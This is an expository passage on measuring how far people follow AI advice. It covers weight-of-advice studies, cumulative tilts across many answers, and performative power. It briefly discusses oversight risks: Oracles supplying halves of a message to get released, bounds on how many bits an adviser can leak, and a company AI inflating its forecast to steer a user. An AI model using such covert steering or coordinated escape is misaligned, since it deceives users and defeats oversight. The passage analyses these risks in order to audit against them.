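*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 measurements from 129 groups totalling 17,296 people. The average weight was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the researchers had described the adviser as low in quality, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when they had described the adviser as high in quality. A lean of 10 in the advice would therefore move the decision by 3.2 if the adviser was described as low in quality and by 4.8 if described as high in quality.

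The description mattered more than anything else Bailey and colleagues examined. They found no effect of age, gender or how individualistic a country's culture is. In their discussion, they treat low-quality and neutral advisers as no different, but they found a difference in their regression (p = 0.037). They could classify the advice as accurate or inaccurate for only 35% of the measurements, so the analysis is a poor guide to whether people can recognise good advice.

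Psychologists often compare the average weight with 0.5, the best weight when two independent estimates are equally good. That is why the ship's captain in the earlier example did best by correcting half of the AI's estimate. A weight of 0.39 would have left her only slightly further off course, typically 7.2 km instead of 7.1. But if the AI's estimate were typically wrong by only 2.5 km, the best weight would be 0.94, which would leave her 2.4 km off course, while a weight of 0.39 would leave her 6.2 km off. Moving only about 40% of the way therefore adds more error as advisers become more accurate than the people they advise.

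The average is also a poor predictor of any particular case. In one of the 129 groups, 37 Americans estimating life expectancy in various countries gave the advice a weight of 0.16. In another, 429 people in a task about buying a car gave it 0.71. Chance differences in who took part explain less than 1% of the variation between the measurements. When the researchers described the adviser neutrally, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with one correct answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones. Many questions people ask chatbots, such as how much to spend on a holiday, are subjective.

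There are signs that small studies with low weights are missing from the published record, so the true average may be lower than 0.39.

### People who ignore advice and people who adopt it whole

An average weight of 0.39 might mean that everyone moves 39% of the way to the advice, or that 39% of people adopt it and the rest ignore it. The difference matters in the flood example. Suppose 100 flood offices each put the chance of a flood at 10%, and an AI tells them it is 1%. Staying is cheaper than evacuating only if the chance is below 5%, so an office stays only if it gives the advice a weight above 5/9, or about 0.56.

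| How the 100 offices respond | Average weight | Offices that stay |
|---|---|---|
| All move 39% of the way | 0.39 | 0 |
| 61 ignore the AI and 39 adopt its estimate | 0.39 | 39 |
| 30 ignore it, 10 adopt it and 60 move 48% of the way | 0.39 | 10 |

If the AI is wrong and a flood is coming, the number of towns full of people could be 0, 10 or 39, and the average weight doesn't show which.

A *hurdle model* separates these groups by treating the response as two stages. In the first, people decline the advice (a weight of 0), adopt it (a weight of 1) or compromise. In the second, those who compromise choose a weight between 0 and 1. Himmelstein describes the first stage as a quick, low-effort choice and the second as a more effortful judgement. The model estimates how likely each choice is in the first stage and the typical weight in the second. To get the overall average, multiply the share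 who compromise by their average weight, then add the share who adopt the advice. For the last row of the table, that is 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.48 = 0.39.

Himmelstein reanalysed three earlier studies and found three peaks in the weights each time, as the model assumes. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied this kind of model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Overall, people compromised most often and fairly rarely adopted the advice in full. The mix varied a great deal between studies, though, and in some, people declined the advice more often than they compromised.

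The stages can also explain why groups differ in the average weight they give advice. In *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, Chinese participants gave advice more weight than German participants because they were more likely to average the adviser's estimate with their own.

An auditor who knows only how far people follow the advice on average could assume, as a pessimistic case, that each person either adopts it fully or ignores it. This assumption gives the largest number of people whom an adviser can move all the way to its preferred option.

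### When the adviser is an AI

Early experiments on algorithms seemed to conflict. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, and named this tendency algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), found that people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. Both results can be true if people favour an algorithm until they see it fail. Both studies predate chatbots that can argue for their advice.

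*The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* compared advice from algorithms, human experts, and systems that combine an algorithm with human oversight. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but didn't use their advice more than the others'. When the researchers stated how accurate each source was, participants made greater use of advice from the more accurate sources, whatever their type.

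In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people on a university course play a city manager and make forecasts, such as how many organisations would apply for a grant. Participants made a first forecast, saw advice and then made a final one. The researchers labelled the advice as coming from a company AI, a personal AI or a human expert, but had written all the numbers in advance.

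With one adviser at a time, the weight depended heavily on how Liu and Sinchaisri calculated it.

| Adviser | One weight fitted to all rounds | Average of individual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Company AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The fitted weight gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast. Suppose a person moves 1 towards advice that is 10 away, and 80 towards advice that is 100 away. Her weights are 0.1 and 0.8, which average 0.45, but the single weight that best fits both rounds is 0.79. The gap between the columns therefore implies that participants moved a larger share of the way towards advice that was far from their own forecast. The experiment with European capitals found the opposite. The results may differ because some first forecasts here were little more than guesses.

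The company AI ranks first by one calculation and last by the other, and the differences between advisers in the last column could all be due to chance. The fitted weight is more useful to an auditor who wants to know how far the advice moved the forecasts in total, while the average of individual weights better describes a typical response.

When participants saw both AIs, the fitted weights were 0.35 for their own first forecast, 0.37 for the company AI and 0.28 for the personal AI. A lean of 10 in the company AI's advice would then move the final forecast by 3.7, compared with 6.5 when it was the only adviser. But if both AIs run on the same model and share the lean, their weights add up to 0.65 and the forecast would again move by 6.5. Participants did different tasks in the two conditions, so the match between the two 6.5 figures may be partly luck.

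A second opinion protects only the people who see it. In some rounds, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's advice. They saw it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and the limit was ten seconds, but in only 20% when the code had ten characters and the limit was eight seconds. More than half of the attempts at the longer code failed. Over the ten rounds that required a code, 20 of the 69 participants never saw the advice and 3 always did. Uptake therefore includes both whether a person obtains the advice and how much weight she then gives it, but most experiments measure only the weight because they show the advice to everyone.

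Liu and Sinchaisri also model a company AI that wants the final forecast to reach a particular target and can predict the personal AI's answer. Suppose the target is 200, a manager's first forecast is 100, and her personal AI will suggest 150. With the weights above, if the company AI forecasts 200, her final forecast is 151. To get her to 200, it has to forecast about 332, because 0.35 × 100 + 0.37 × 332 + 0.28 × 150 = 200. If she then doesn't ask her personal AI, the model predicts a final forecast of about 219. The company AI can hit its target exactly if she always asks or never asks, and it loses most when it can't tell which she will do.

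They tested a simple version of this idea for a benign purpose, cancelling the personal AI's mistakes. The company AI's forecast missed the truth by as much as the personal AI's did, but in the opposite direction. Participants' average error was 24.9, compared with 30.3 when the company AI didn't adjust its forecast, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Part of the remaining error came from participants' own first forecasts, which the adjustment did not account for.

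### What people report and what they do

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a much larger trial outside the judge-advisor format. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, randomly assigning most to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships and a control group to discuss hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem reported following the AI's advice.

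The control group makes that figure harder to interpret, because 59.5% of those who had chatted about hobbies also reported following the AI's advice. The chatbot gave some advice in these conversations, so the control group doesn't show what people do without advice. But such a high rate suggests that people readily answer "yes" to this question. Luettgau and colleagues warn that participants may have misremembered, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

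A better controlled comparison in the same trial is between two groups that both discussed a personal problem. When GPT-4o could see a participant's background and survey answers, 77.7% reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% when it couldn't. Both groups had the same reasons to misreport, so the 4-percentage-point gap is probably a real but small effect. Luettgau and colleagues found no sign that people followed high-stakes advice less often, and more than 60% reported following it.

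Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, observed a real decision instead of asking about one. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity if they won. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with nobody.

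| Advice | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| From the AI | £25.8 | £21.9 to £29.7 |
| From a person | £28.3 | £24.5 to £32.2 |
| None | £30.4 | £26.2 to £34.5 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Participants nevertheless rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, so their opinion of the adviser was again a poor predictor of its effect.

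The result does not show that the advice had no effect. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the AI's effect on donations from a cut of about £10, a third of what people gave without advice, to a rise of about £1. Average donations can also match when some people give more and others give less. Two people who talked to the AI cut their donations by £73 and £96 from the amounts they had first stated.

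Several differences between the two studies could explain why one found that people often followed the advice and the other found little change. The most important is that they measured different things. A person follows advice whenever her actions agree with it, even if she would have done the same without it. Suppose 100 people with a sore knee ask an AI whether to see a doctor, and 70 of them were already going to go. The AI tells all of them to go, and 75 do. A survey would find that 75% followed the advice, although the advice changed only five decisions.

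Chatbots often give advice that people already agree with. In the donation study, the AI endorsed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.7, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.9. But when the researchers asked the same model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. A tester who had only asked the model this question would have expected it to push people towards generosity, but in conversation it adjusted its advice to them.

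The decisions also differed. Someone with a career problem may have no plan, so an AI that suggests one can have a large effect. Participants in the donation study had already stated an amount, and that amount strongly predicted their final choice. Self-reports could also account for part of the gap, but how much is unknown because nobody checked what participants in the trial had done.

The donation result doesn't mean that AI can't change choices with real consequences. In the book experiment, the share of people who chose to receive a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them. ChatGPT-5.5 was given no such instruction in the donation study. To measure how much advice changes behaviour, a researcher has to choose the recommendation at random, as some experiments on political persuasion do, and observe what people do with and without it.

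### Where the weight of advice goes wrong

The formula divides by the distance between the advice and the first estimate, so it is unstable when that distance is small. Here a person starts at 100 and finishes at 105 each time.

| Advice | Weight of advice |
|---|---|
| 160 | 0.08 |
| 110 | 0.5 |
| 102 | 2.5 |
| 100 | undefined |
| 98 | −2.5 |

If someone's first estimate is 100 and the advice is 102, raising the estimate by 5 gives a weight larger than full adoption, even though the change could be only second thoughts. Researchers often leave out cases where the gap between the first estimate and the advice is small. Liu and Sinchaisri left out gaps below 5 when averaging individual weights, and other cut-offs hardly changed their results. But leaving these cases out also excludes a real kind of influence. An AI that agrees with a doctor's first diagnosis may lead her to cancel a test,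 and the weight of advice can't measure that effect.

Weights below 0 or above 1 can also reflect real behavior. A person who distrusts a source may deliberately move away from its advice. Researchers usually record these negative weights as 0, which makes advice look more influential than it is. If five people have a weight of 0.4 and five have −0.4, the true average is 0, but the recorded average is 0.2. Bailey and colleagues think this is seldom a serious problem, because most final estimates fall between the first estimate and the advice.

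A weight above 1 can be reasonable when the advice rests on independent evidence that supports the person's own view. Suppose a gardener thinks there is a 60% chance of frost, and an AI that has seen different evidence puts it at 70%. If both started at 50% before seeing any evidence, the combined odds are 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5, or a 78% chance. If she moves to 78%, her weight is (78 − 60) / (70 − 60) = 1.8. The formula assumes that people average the two estimates, so it makes her look gullible even though she combined the evidence correctly.

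Laboratory tasks may not predict what people do when a lot is at stake. In Harvey and Fischer's *Taking advice* (1997), experienced judges took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, apparently to share responsibility. This suggests that low-stakes tasks underestimate how far people follow advice. Luettgau and colleagues found no increase with higher stakes, but they didn't assign the stakes at random, and they relied on self-reports. Laboratory participants also see advice only once, usually on a screen and from an anonymous source, whereas real users choose when to ask and may come to rely on the system more or less over time.

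The procedure also requires a first estimate, which a real user may not have. Someone who asks a chatbot how long a smoked ham keeps in the fridge may have no idea, and any figure she gives for the experiment would be a guess. Comparing her final answer with those of similar people who got no advice removes the need for a first estimate.

Most chatbot answers aren't single numbers, and wording matters even when the subject is a probability. In *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, Strueder and Windschitl cite earlier work showing that people combine verbal forecasts differently from numerical ones. People more often settle on a judgement more extreme than either forecast when both forecasts are "rather likely" than when both are numbers.

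A choice between options, such as surgery or physiotherapy, has no distance to divide by, so a researcher can count how many more people choose an option with the advice than without it, and convert that shift into pragmatic information.

For open-ended text, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) compared the advice that participants wrote about a dilemma with the messages from their own chatbot conversation. Because any two texts about the same dilemma will share some words, it also compared the advice with messages from another participant's conversation about that dilemma with the same model. Participants' writing was closer to their own chatbot's messages, which suggests that they took something from the conversation. Their texts didn't become more alike as a group, so a researcher who looked only for convergence would have missed the influence. Similar wording doesn't show that the chatbot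 changed a person's decision, because she can borrow its phrases to defend a decision she had already made.

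## Adding up many answers to one user or institution

Someone who consults an adviser every week receives hundreds of answers over a few years. Short answers can together convey a longer message, and slight biases can add up to a large bias, so measuring one answer may reveal little about the whole series.

### Combining short answers

Experts can approve every answer on a list without checking the pairs those answers form, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example of two 5-bit answers. A cleaning assistant's list might include "use bleach" and "use ammonia". Each is ordinary advice, but mixing the two chemicals produces a poisonous gas.

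The danger is greatest when an adviser gains something from creating such a pair, so Armstrong and O'Rourke have the user check the first Oracle's answer, reward it and shut it down before starting the second. The first Oracle then has nothing to gain from the second one's answer. If nobody can judge the first answer until the second arrives, both rewards depend on the combined result, and each Oracle could gain by supplying half of a message that gets them both released.

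Some questions can be split into parts that the user can check one at a time. Suppose one of a factory's 1,024 valves is leaking, and the valves are spread evenly over 32 buildings. The first 5-bit answer can name the building, and an engineer can confirm the loss of pressure there before asking which valve it is. A 10-bit code for a safe can't be checked in parts, because the safe opens only for the whole code and gives no sign that the first half is right.

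Settling each answer removes the incentive to combine answers, but the reader still receives all the bits. An office that asks one yes/no question every working day gets 30 bits in six weeks, which makes the M-times-p bound useless even if random answers would lead to a disaster only one time in a billion.

### When leakage grows slowly

The total doesn't always grow by the same amount with each exchange. Mestel studies systems that two people, Alice and Bob, use at once, and asks how much Bob can learn about what Alice is doing. For a deterministic system, which always responds in the same way to the same inputs, the most he can learn is log2 of the largest number of different records he could end up with under any one way of behaving.

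Mestel proves that if such a system has finitely many internal states, this quantity grows either in proportion to the number of steps, n, or no faster than a multiple of log n. An efficient algorithm can determine which case applies.

The simplest example of fast growth is a relay that passes Alice's messages to Bob. If she can send one of two symbols at each step, she can send n bits in n steps. Mestel describes a scheduler for a shared resource, such as a printer, as an example of slow growth. Bob starts with priority. Alice takes priority when she first asks for the printer and keeps it until she stops using it. Bob then has priority permanently. Alice can choose only when to start and stop, so there are about n²/2 possible records after n steps.

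| Steps | Relay | Scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 bits | about 5 bits |
| 100 | 100 bits | about 12 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | about 19 bits |

Mestel calls the fast case dangerous because the chance of guessing a secret can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The slow case is usually safe, but not always.

An engineer could use this difference to limit an adviser. An AI that sends the flood office "evacuate" or "stay" every day works like the relay and can send 365 bits a year. If it can raise the alarm only once a year and cancel it only once, there are about 66,000 possible patterns, or 16 bits, but then it can't warn of a second flood that year. The theorem doesn't cover systems that respond partly at random, as chatbots usually do, and Mestel leaves that case as an open problem.

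### A small lean over many years

In ordinary use, a *tilt* is a more likely problem than a hidden message. A tilt is a small systematic lean in a system's answers towards one option. Suppose an office that awards small grants follows 200 yes/no recommendations a year from an AI. The right answer is yes for 50% of applications, but the AI says yes to 52%, which adds 4 yeses a year.

Nobody is likely to notice. If each application is as likely as not to deserve a grant, even a perfect adviser wouldn't say yes exactly 100 times a year. The count would typically be about 7 above or below 100. For n answers and a tilt of t:

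extra yeses = t × n

chance variation = 0.5 × √n

The tilt's effect grows in proportion to the number of answers, n, but chance variation grows only with the square root of n. With four times as many answers, the tilt produces four times as many extra yeses, while chance variation only doubles.

| Years | Answers | Extra yeses | Chance variation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
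| 3 | 600 | 12 | 12.2 | 1.0 |
| 12.5 | 2,500 | 50 | 25 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 200 | 50 | 4.0 |

Statisticians usually want a result to be about two standard errors from what chance would produce, which here means a ratio of 2. The office reaches that ratio after 2,500 answers, or more than 12 years. Even then, it has only about an even chance of seeing a count that extreme, because random variation can offset part of the tilt. For an 80% chance, it needs about 4,900 answers, or more than 24 years.

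Setting the ratio to 2 gives n = 1/t², and the number of extra yeses at that point is t × n = 1/t. A tilt of 10 percentage points reaches that ratio after 100 answers, with 10 extra yeses. A tilt of 1 point takes 10,000 answers and produces 100 extra yeses. So if someone is relying on the record to reveal the tilt, a smaller one does more total damage before it is detected. If each undeserved grant wastes 10,000, the 2-point tilt has cost the office 500,000 by the time the ratio reaches 2.

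An auditor with access to the system doesn't need to wait that long. She can give it thousands of invented applications in a day, though she will catch only a tilt that also affects invented cases. She can also pool records from many offices that use the same system.

The calculation assumes she knows that yes is the right answer for 50% of applications. If the right share could equally well be 52%, no record of the AI's answers, however long, can reveal the tilt. She would then need a separate judgement of which applications deserved a grant.

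### Abelson's paradox

Psychologists often report an effect's size as the share of variance it explains, and by that measure a tilt looks negligible. In the classic paper *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, Abelson (1985) asked how much of the variance in the results of single at-bats (turns at batting) in professional baseball comes from differences in skill between players. The share is tiny, although skill clearly matters in baseball.

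Suppose baseball players get a hit in 27% of at-bats on average, and their true rates typically differ from that by 2.5 percentage points. For a single at-bat, skill explains 0.025² / (0.27 × 0.73), or about 0.3% of the variance. Over a season of 500 at-bats, most of the luck averages out, and skill explains about 61% of the variance in players' averages. A player who hits 29.5% of the time gets 25 more hits in the season than one who hits 24.5% of the time.

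The grant office's tilt is even smaller by this measure. If one adviser says yes 50% of the time, another says yes 52% of the time, and each gives half of the answers, the choice of adviser would explain 0.04% of the variance in single answers. Low figures like this also occur in medicine. *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained*, a page from a statistics textbook, cites Rosenthal's 1990 finding that aspirin roughly halved the risk of a heart attack but explained only 0.11% of the variance.

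The paradox depends on the effects adding up. Hits add up over a season, and so do grants. The effects of many answers on a person's opinions and habits may not, because she can learn from earlier answers, forget them or lose trust in their source.

### Why the effects of advice don't simply add

Trust changes with experience. If the office follows only half of the AI's recommendations, the tilt produces 2 extra yeses a year instead of 4, and if the office comes to follow 90%, it produces 3.6. Research on algorithm aversion suggests that a visible mistake can reduce the influence of every later answer. A 2-point tilt causes few visible mistakes, so trust may keep growing while the tilt continues to add yeses.

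People also carry advice over to later questions. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, analysed the answers of 189 students who estimated distances between European capitals. After ten practice rounds without advice, some students saw an earlier participant's estimate in each of the next twenty rounds, and the rest saw none. The table gives the average error in those later rounds, as a percentage of the true distance.

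| | First estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| With advice | 47% | 43% |
| No advice | 70% | 71% |

The students with advice were already much more accurate before they saw the advice on a given distance, presumably because earlier answers had taught them roughly how far apart European capitals are. Only 5 points of their 28-percentage-point advantage came from moving towards the advice on the current question. The other 83% of the advantage came from what they had learned in earlier rounds.

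The usual weight of advice misses this carry-over because it is measured from the person's first estimate in each round. The shopkeeper who expected to sell 100 umbrellas ordered 124 after seeing a forecast of 160, a weight of 0.4. If her own first estimate is 130 after a year of similar forecasts, and a forecast of 160 then moves her to 142, her weight is still 0.4. But she now orders 42 more umbrellas than she would have without the AI. To measure the full effect, a researcher needs a comparison group that never gets the advice.

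Advice that is obviously bad may carry over less. In a second experiment, Schultze and colleagues had 132 students estimate the weight of household objects. The adviser was the best, the middle or the worst of 61 earlier participants, and the students knew which. First estimates were off by 84% with the best adviser, 120% with the middle one, 199% with no adviser and 235% with the worst. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance, but with about 33 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed some harm. The students also knew that their adviser had come last, whereas an office would not be warned that its AI has a 2-point tilt.

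An early answer can also affect which questions a person asks later. Suppose a council asks an AI whether to repair its old library or build a new one, and the AI slightly favours building. The council then asks 30 questions about land, architects and loans, and the AI answers them all accurately. An auditor checking those 30 answers would find nothing wrong, even if the first answer led the council to build. To detect this effect, a researcher would have to vary the first answer at random across many councils and compare what they decide.

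A single conversation can change whom a person wants to consult next. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, randomly assigned people to talk for five minutes about a recent emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. This held both for people who had originally wanted an AI and for people who had wanted a human. If a similar shift led the grant office to take twice as many decisions to the AI, the same 2-point tilt would produce 8 extra yeses a year instead of 4.

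Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If an AI tells a shop to order 10 umbrellas too many in March and 10 too few in April, the stock ends up where it should be. Errors cancel less well when a decision can't be reversed. If the AI's advice leads the flood office to wrongly stay once and wrongly evacuate once, the errors have no net direction, but the first costs 95 million more than the right choice and the second costs 5 million more. An auditor should add up the costs of errors as well as their net direction.

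Finally, influence can fade between answers. Suppose each answer moves a person's view by s, and a share r of any shift survives until the next answer. After n answers the total shift is:

s × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If r is 1, the shifts don't fade and their total is n × s. The table is for a view measured on a scale from 0 to 100, with 200 answers that each shift it by 0.1 points.

| Share that survives until the next answer | Total shift after 200 answers |
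|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 90% | 1 |
| 99% | 8.7 |
| 100% | 20 |

The total depends strongly on r. If a shift loses a tenth of its size between answers, the total never exceeds ten times the effect of one answer, however many questions the person asks.

### Which effects last

*Deflecting the Value Compass* measured an effect that disappeared almost at once. In each of three rounds, 200 American adults read about someone's dilemma, wrote advice and rated from 1 to 6 how much they identified with different values. In the second round, 150 of them first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had instructed not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The other 50 read a fixed text written by AI.

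Right after talking to a model, people gave personal interests, especially success and status, more weight relative to social ones. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points larger than in the group that only read, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. On the next dilemma, with no AI involved, the difference was between −0.06 and +0.08 points and could be due to chance. So r in the formula was close to zero over a few minutes. Each person had only one conversation, though, so we can't tell from this experiment whether daily conversations would have a lasting effect.

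Deliberate persuasion can last longer. The same paper cites an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which people chatted for five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change their moral judgements. The change was still there two weeks later, while neutral chats produced no change. An auditor therefore can't take a figure for r from a chatbot that tried to stay neutral and apply it to one that was steering.

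*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people through five daily conversations of 15 to 20 minutes about their relationships with other people. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. One remembered nothing between sessions, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and the third received a profile based on a survey the participant filled in.

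In all three groups, people's ratings of how readily they would take the chatbot's advice rose by about 0.08 standard deviations per daily session, or roughly a third of a standard deviation between the first day and the fifth. Participants also came to feel closer to the chatbot and rate it as more competent. Closeness and perceived competence didn't grow faster when the chatbot had more information about the user.

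Personalisation made people less receptive to the advice at first. Compared with the group whose chatbot remembered nothing, first-day uptake was 0.35 standard deviations lower in the group whose chatbot would later receive summaries and 0.41 lower in the group with profiles. The profile group then caught up slightly faster, closing about half of the gap by the fifth day. There was nothing to summarise on the first day, so the early gap may be due more to the chatbot's instructions to personalise its replies than to the personal details.

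The study had no group without AI, so part of the daily rise may reflect people getting used to the study. About one in ten of those who started dropped out, and they may have liked the chatbot less than those who stayed. The uptake figures are ratings, and nobody checked whether participants acted on the advice. After the five days, participants in two of the groups reported being less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, but those whose chatbot had a survey profile didn't report this.

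Shi and colleagues' longest study, carried out with OpenAI, lasted 28 days and has a better comparison. The researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. Before and after the study, the 981 people in the final sample said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human about them.

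| Topic | Would choose an AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The group with non-personal topics used ChatGPT just as regularly, and its preferences hardly changed. The topic therefore mattered more than how often people talked. People whose conversations contained more validation of their feelings were also more likely to choose an AI at the end. This is only an association, since the researchers didn't vary how much validation ChatGPT gave.

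These shifts lasted through a month of daily use and appeared in a survey that people could answer without ChatGPT in front of them. But the study recorded stated preferences, not whom people actually turned to. More than 2,500 people enrolled, and the final sample includes only those who kept up the daily conversations and completed the surveys.

Neither the five-day study nor the 28-day study followed people after the conversations stopped, so neither gives a value for r. A researcher could find one by repeating the questions after participants spend a few weeks without AI. Until then, a cautious auditor can assume that nothing fades and count each answer's effect in full. The true total could still be higher, because if uptake keeps rising with use, as it did over the five days, later answers may each have more effect than the first.

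## Adding up small effects across millions of users

### One error shared by a million people

The grant office's tilt built up over the years because every answer leaned the same way. If many people each get one answer from the same system, a similar tilt builds up in a single day.

Suppose a million households each estimate how many litres of heating oil they will need this winter. Their estimates are typically off by 10 litres, and the errors are independent, so one household's mistake tells you nothing about its neighbour's. They all consult the same AI, whose advice is 1 litre too high for everyone. If they give it a weight of 0.39, the average weight of advice in experiments, each household ends up with:

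final error = 0.61 × own error + 0.39 × 1

The advice helps each household, reducing its typical error from 10 litres to 6.1. The households' own errors are independent, so they largely cancel when averaged. Their effect on the average shrinks with the square root of the number of households, to 0.61 × 10 / √1,000,000, or about 0.006 litres. The AI's error doesn't cancel, and it moves the average by 0.39 litres. The oil supplier therefore receives orders for 390,000 litres too many, whereas without the AI the total would typically have been within 10,000 litres of the correct amount.

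| People asking | Typical error of the average, no AI | Typical error of the average, same AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.39 |

The AI improves the average for groups of up to about 410 people and worsens it for larger ones. If every household had its own adviser, each with an independent error of about 1 litre, the advisers' errors would also cancel, leaving an average error of only 0.0004 litres. Four equally popular AIs with independent errors would typically leave about 0.2 litres, half as much as one AI. But AIs trained on similar data probably make similar mistakes. If they shared four-fifths of the variance in their errors, using four AIs instead of one would cut the error only from 0.39 to 0.36 litres.

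A shared adviser also makes failures happen together. Suppose a storm threatens 1,000 towns, and each flood office asks an AI that has a 1% chance of missing the danger. If the towns use 1,000 separate AIs that err independently, about 10 towns typically get no warning, and almost never more than 25. If they all use one AI that either detects the danger everywhere or misses it everywhere, all 1,000 towns go unwarned in one storm out of 100 on average. The average is 10 towns per storm in both cases, but rescue services that can cope with 50 towns would be overwhelmed only in the second.

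### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of how much a firm can change what its users do. They had platforms such as video sites in mind, but the definition fits an adviser equally well:

P = max over f of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the group of users and |U| is their number. z(u) describes what user u does now, z_f(u) is what she would do if the firm took action f, and "dist" is the distance between the two. E averages over chance. P is therefore the average change in the firm's users under the action that changes them most on average.

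Suppose a firm's chatbot forecasts umbrella sales for shopkeepers, who give its forecasts a weight of 0.39 when deciding how many to order. If the firm could shift every forecast by up to 10 umbrellas, it could shift the average order by up to 3.9, so P is 3.9. If it could shift them by up to 20, P would be 7.8. P depends on which actions the auditor thinks the firm could take and which kind of behaviour she measures.

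A distance has no direction, so changes in opposite directions don't cancel. If the chatbot raised half the orders by 3.9 and lowered the other half by 3.9, the total would stay the same, but this action would still count as a change of 3.9 per user. Hardt and colleagues also distinguish power from harm, since a large change might be good for users.

A firm that wants accurate predictions can learn what its users do, or it can push them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. "Performative Power" proves that if a firm only learns from past data, its prediction loss is at most 4 × L × P higher than if it also took its own effect on users into account. L is how sharply the loss responds to changes in behaviour, and P is the firm's performative power, the most it can change users' behaviour on average. A firm with no performative power therefore gains nothing by steering.

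The worry is much older than machine learning. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any forecast published with authority and reach would change the economy it described, making economic forecasting impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some published forecast will still come true as long as the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. The prediction of 10.5 for the fictional company's profit was an example. Such a forecast is accurate, but it still changes the outcome.

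Competition can reduce performative power. In a model with two firms offering the same service, Hardt and colleagues find that neither has any, because users go to whichever firm treats them better. Personalisation increases performative power, because a firm that can treat each user differently can push each one as far as that user will go. The competition result assumes that users can tell which firm treats them better, but a user can't see a 2-point tilt. In a related model, firms that act together regain the power of a monopoly. Several chatbots that lean the same way might come close to that power without any agreement between their makers.

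P is hard to calculate because nobody can list everything a firm might do. But P is a maximum, so the effect of any single action gives a lower bound. Hardt and colleagues use the effect of swapping the top two advertisements on a search page. An earlier study by Narayanan and Kalyanam had compared advertisements with scores just above and just below the cut-off for the top position. The top position earned 0.0048 more clicks each time an advertisement appeared, a 21% increase over the second position's rate of about 0.0233. Over a million searches, this adds 4,800 clicks.

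The bound holds only if what one person sees doesn't affect what another does. That condition is reasonable for advertisements but doubtful for advice. If a chatbot sends everyone to the same quiet beach, later arrivals will find it crowded and go elsewhere.

Mendler-Dünner and Hardt later took part in a direct experiment, in which a browser extension randomly rearranged people's search results and recorded how their clicks changed. The method works without the search company's cooperation, and a similar extension could reorder the options in a chatbot's answer.

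### Facebook's message to voters

Before chatbots, the best-known test of a small effect at very large scale was a Facebook experiment that showed users a message encouraging them to vote in the 2010 American congressional elections. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) report in *Social influence and political mobilization* that the message increased actual voting, and that a repeat during the 2012 presidential election did too. They had reason to expect a smaller effect in 2012, because voters already hear from many campaigns in a presidential year.

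Detecting a small effect requires a very large experiment. Suppose a message raises turnout from 50% to 50.4%. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 245,000 people in each group to detect the change, and a survey of a few thousand would most likely miss it. If 60 million people saw the message, 240,000 more of them would vote. Usually only the company that runs a system can experiment on hundreds of thousands of people, so outsiders may be unable to detect effects that matter in total.

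### Experiments on political persuasion

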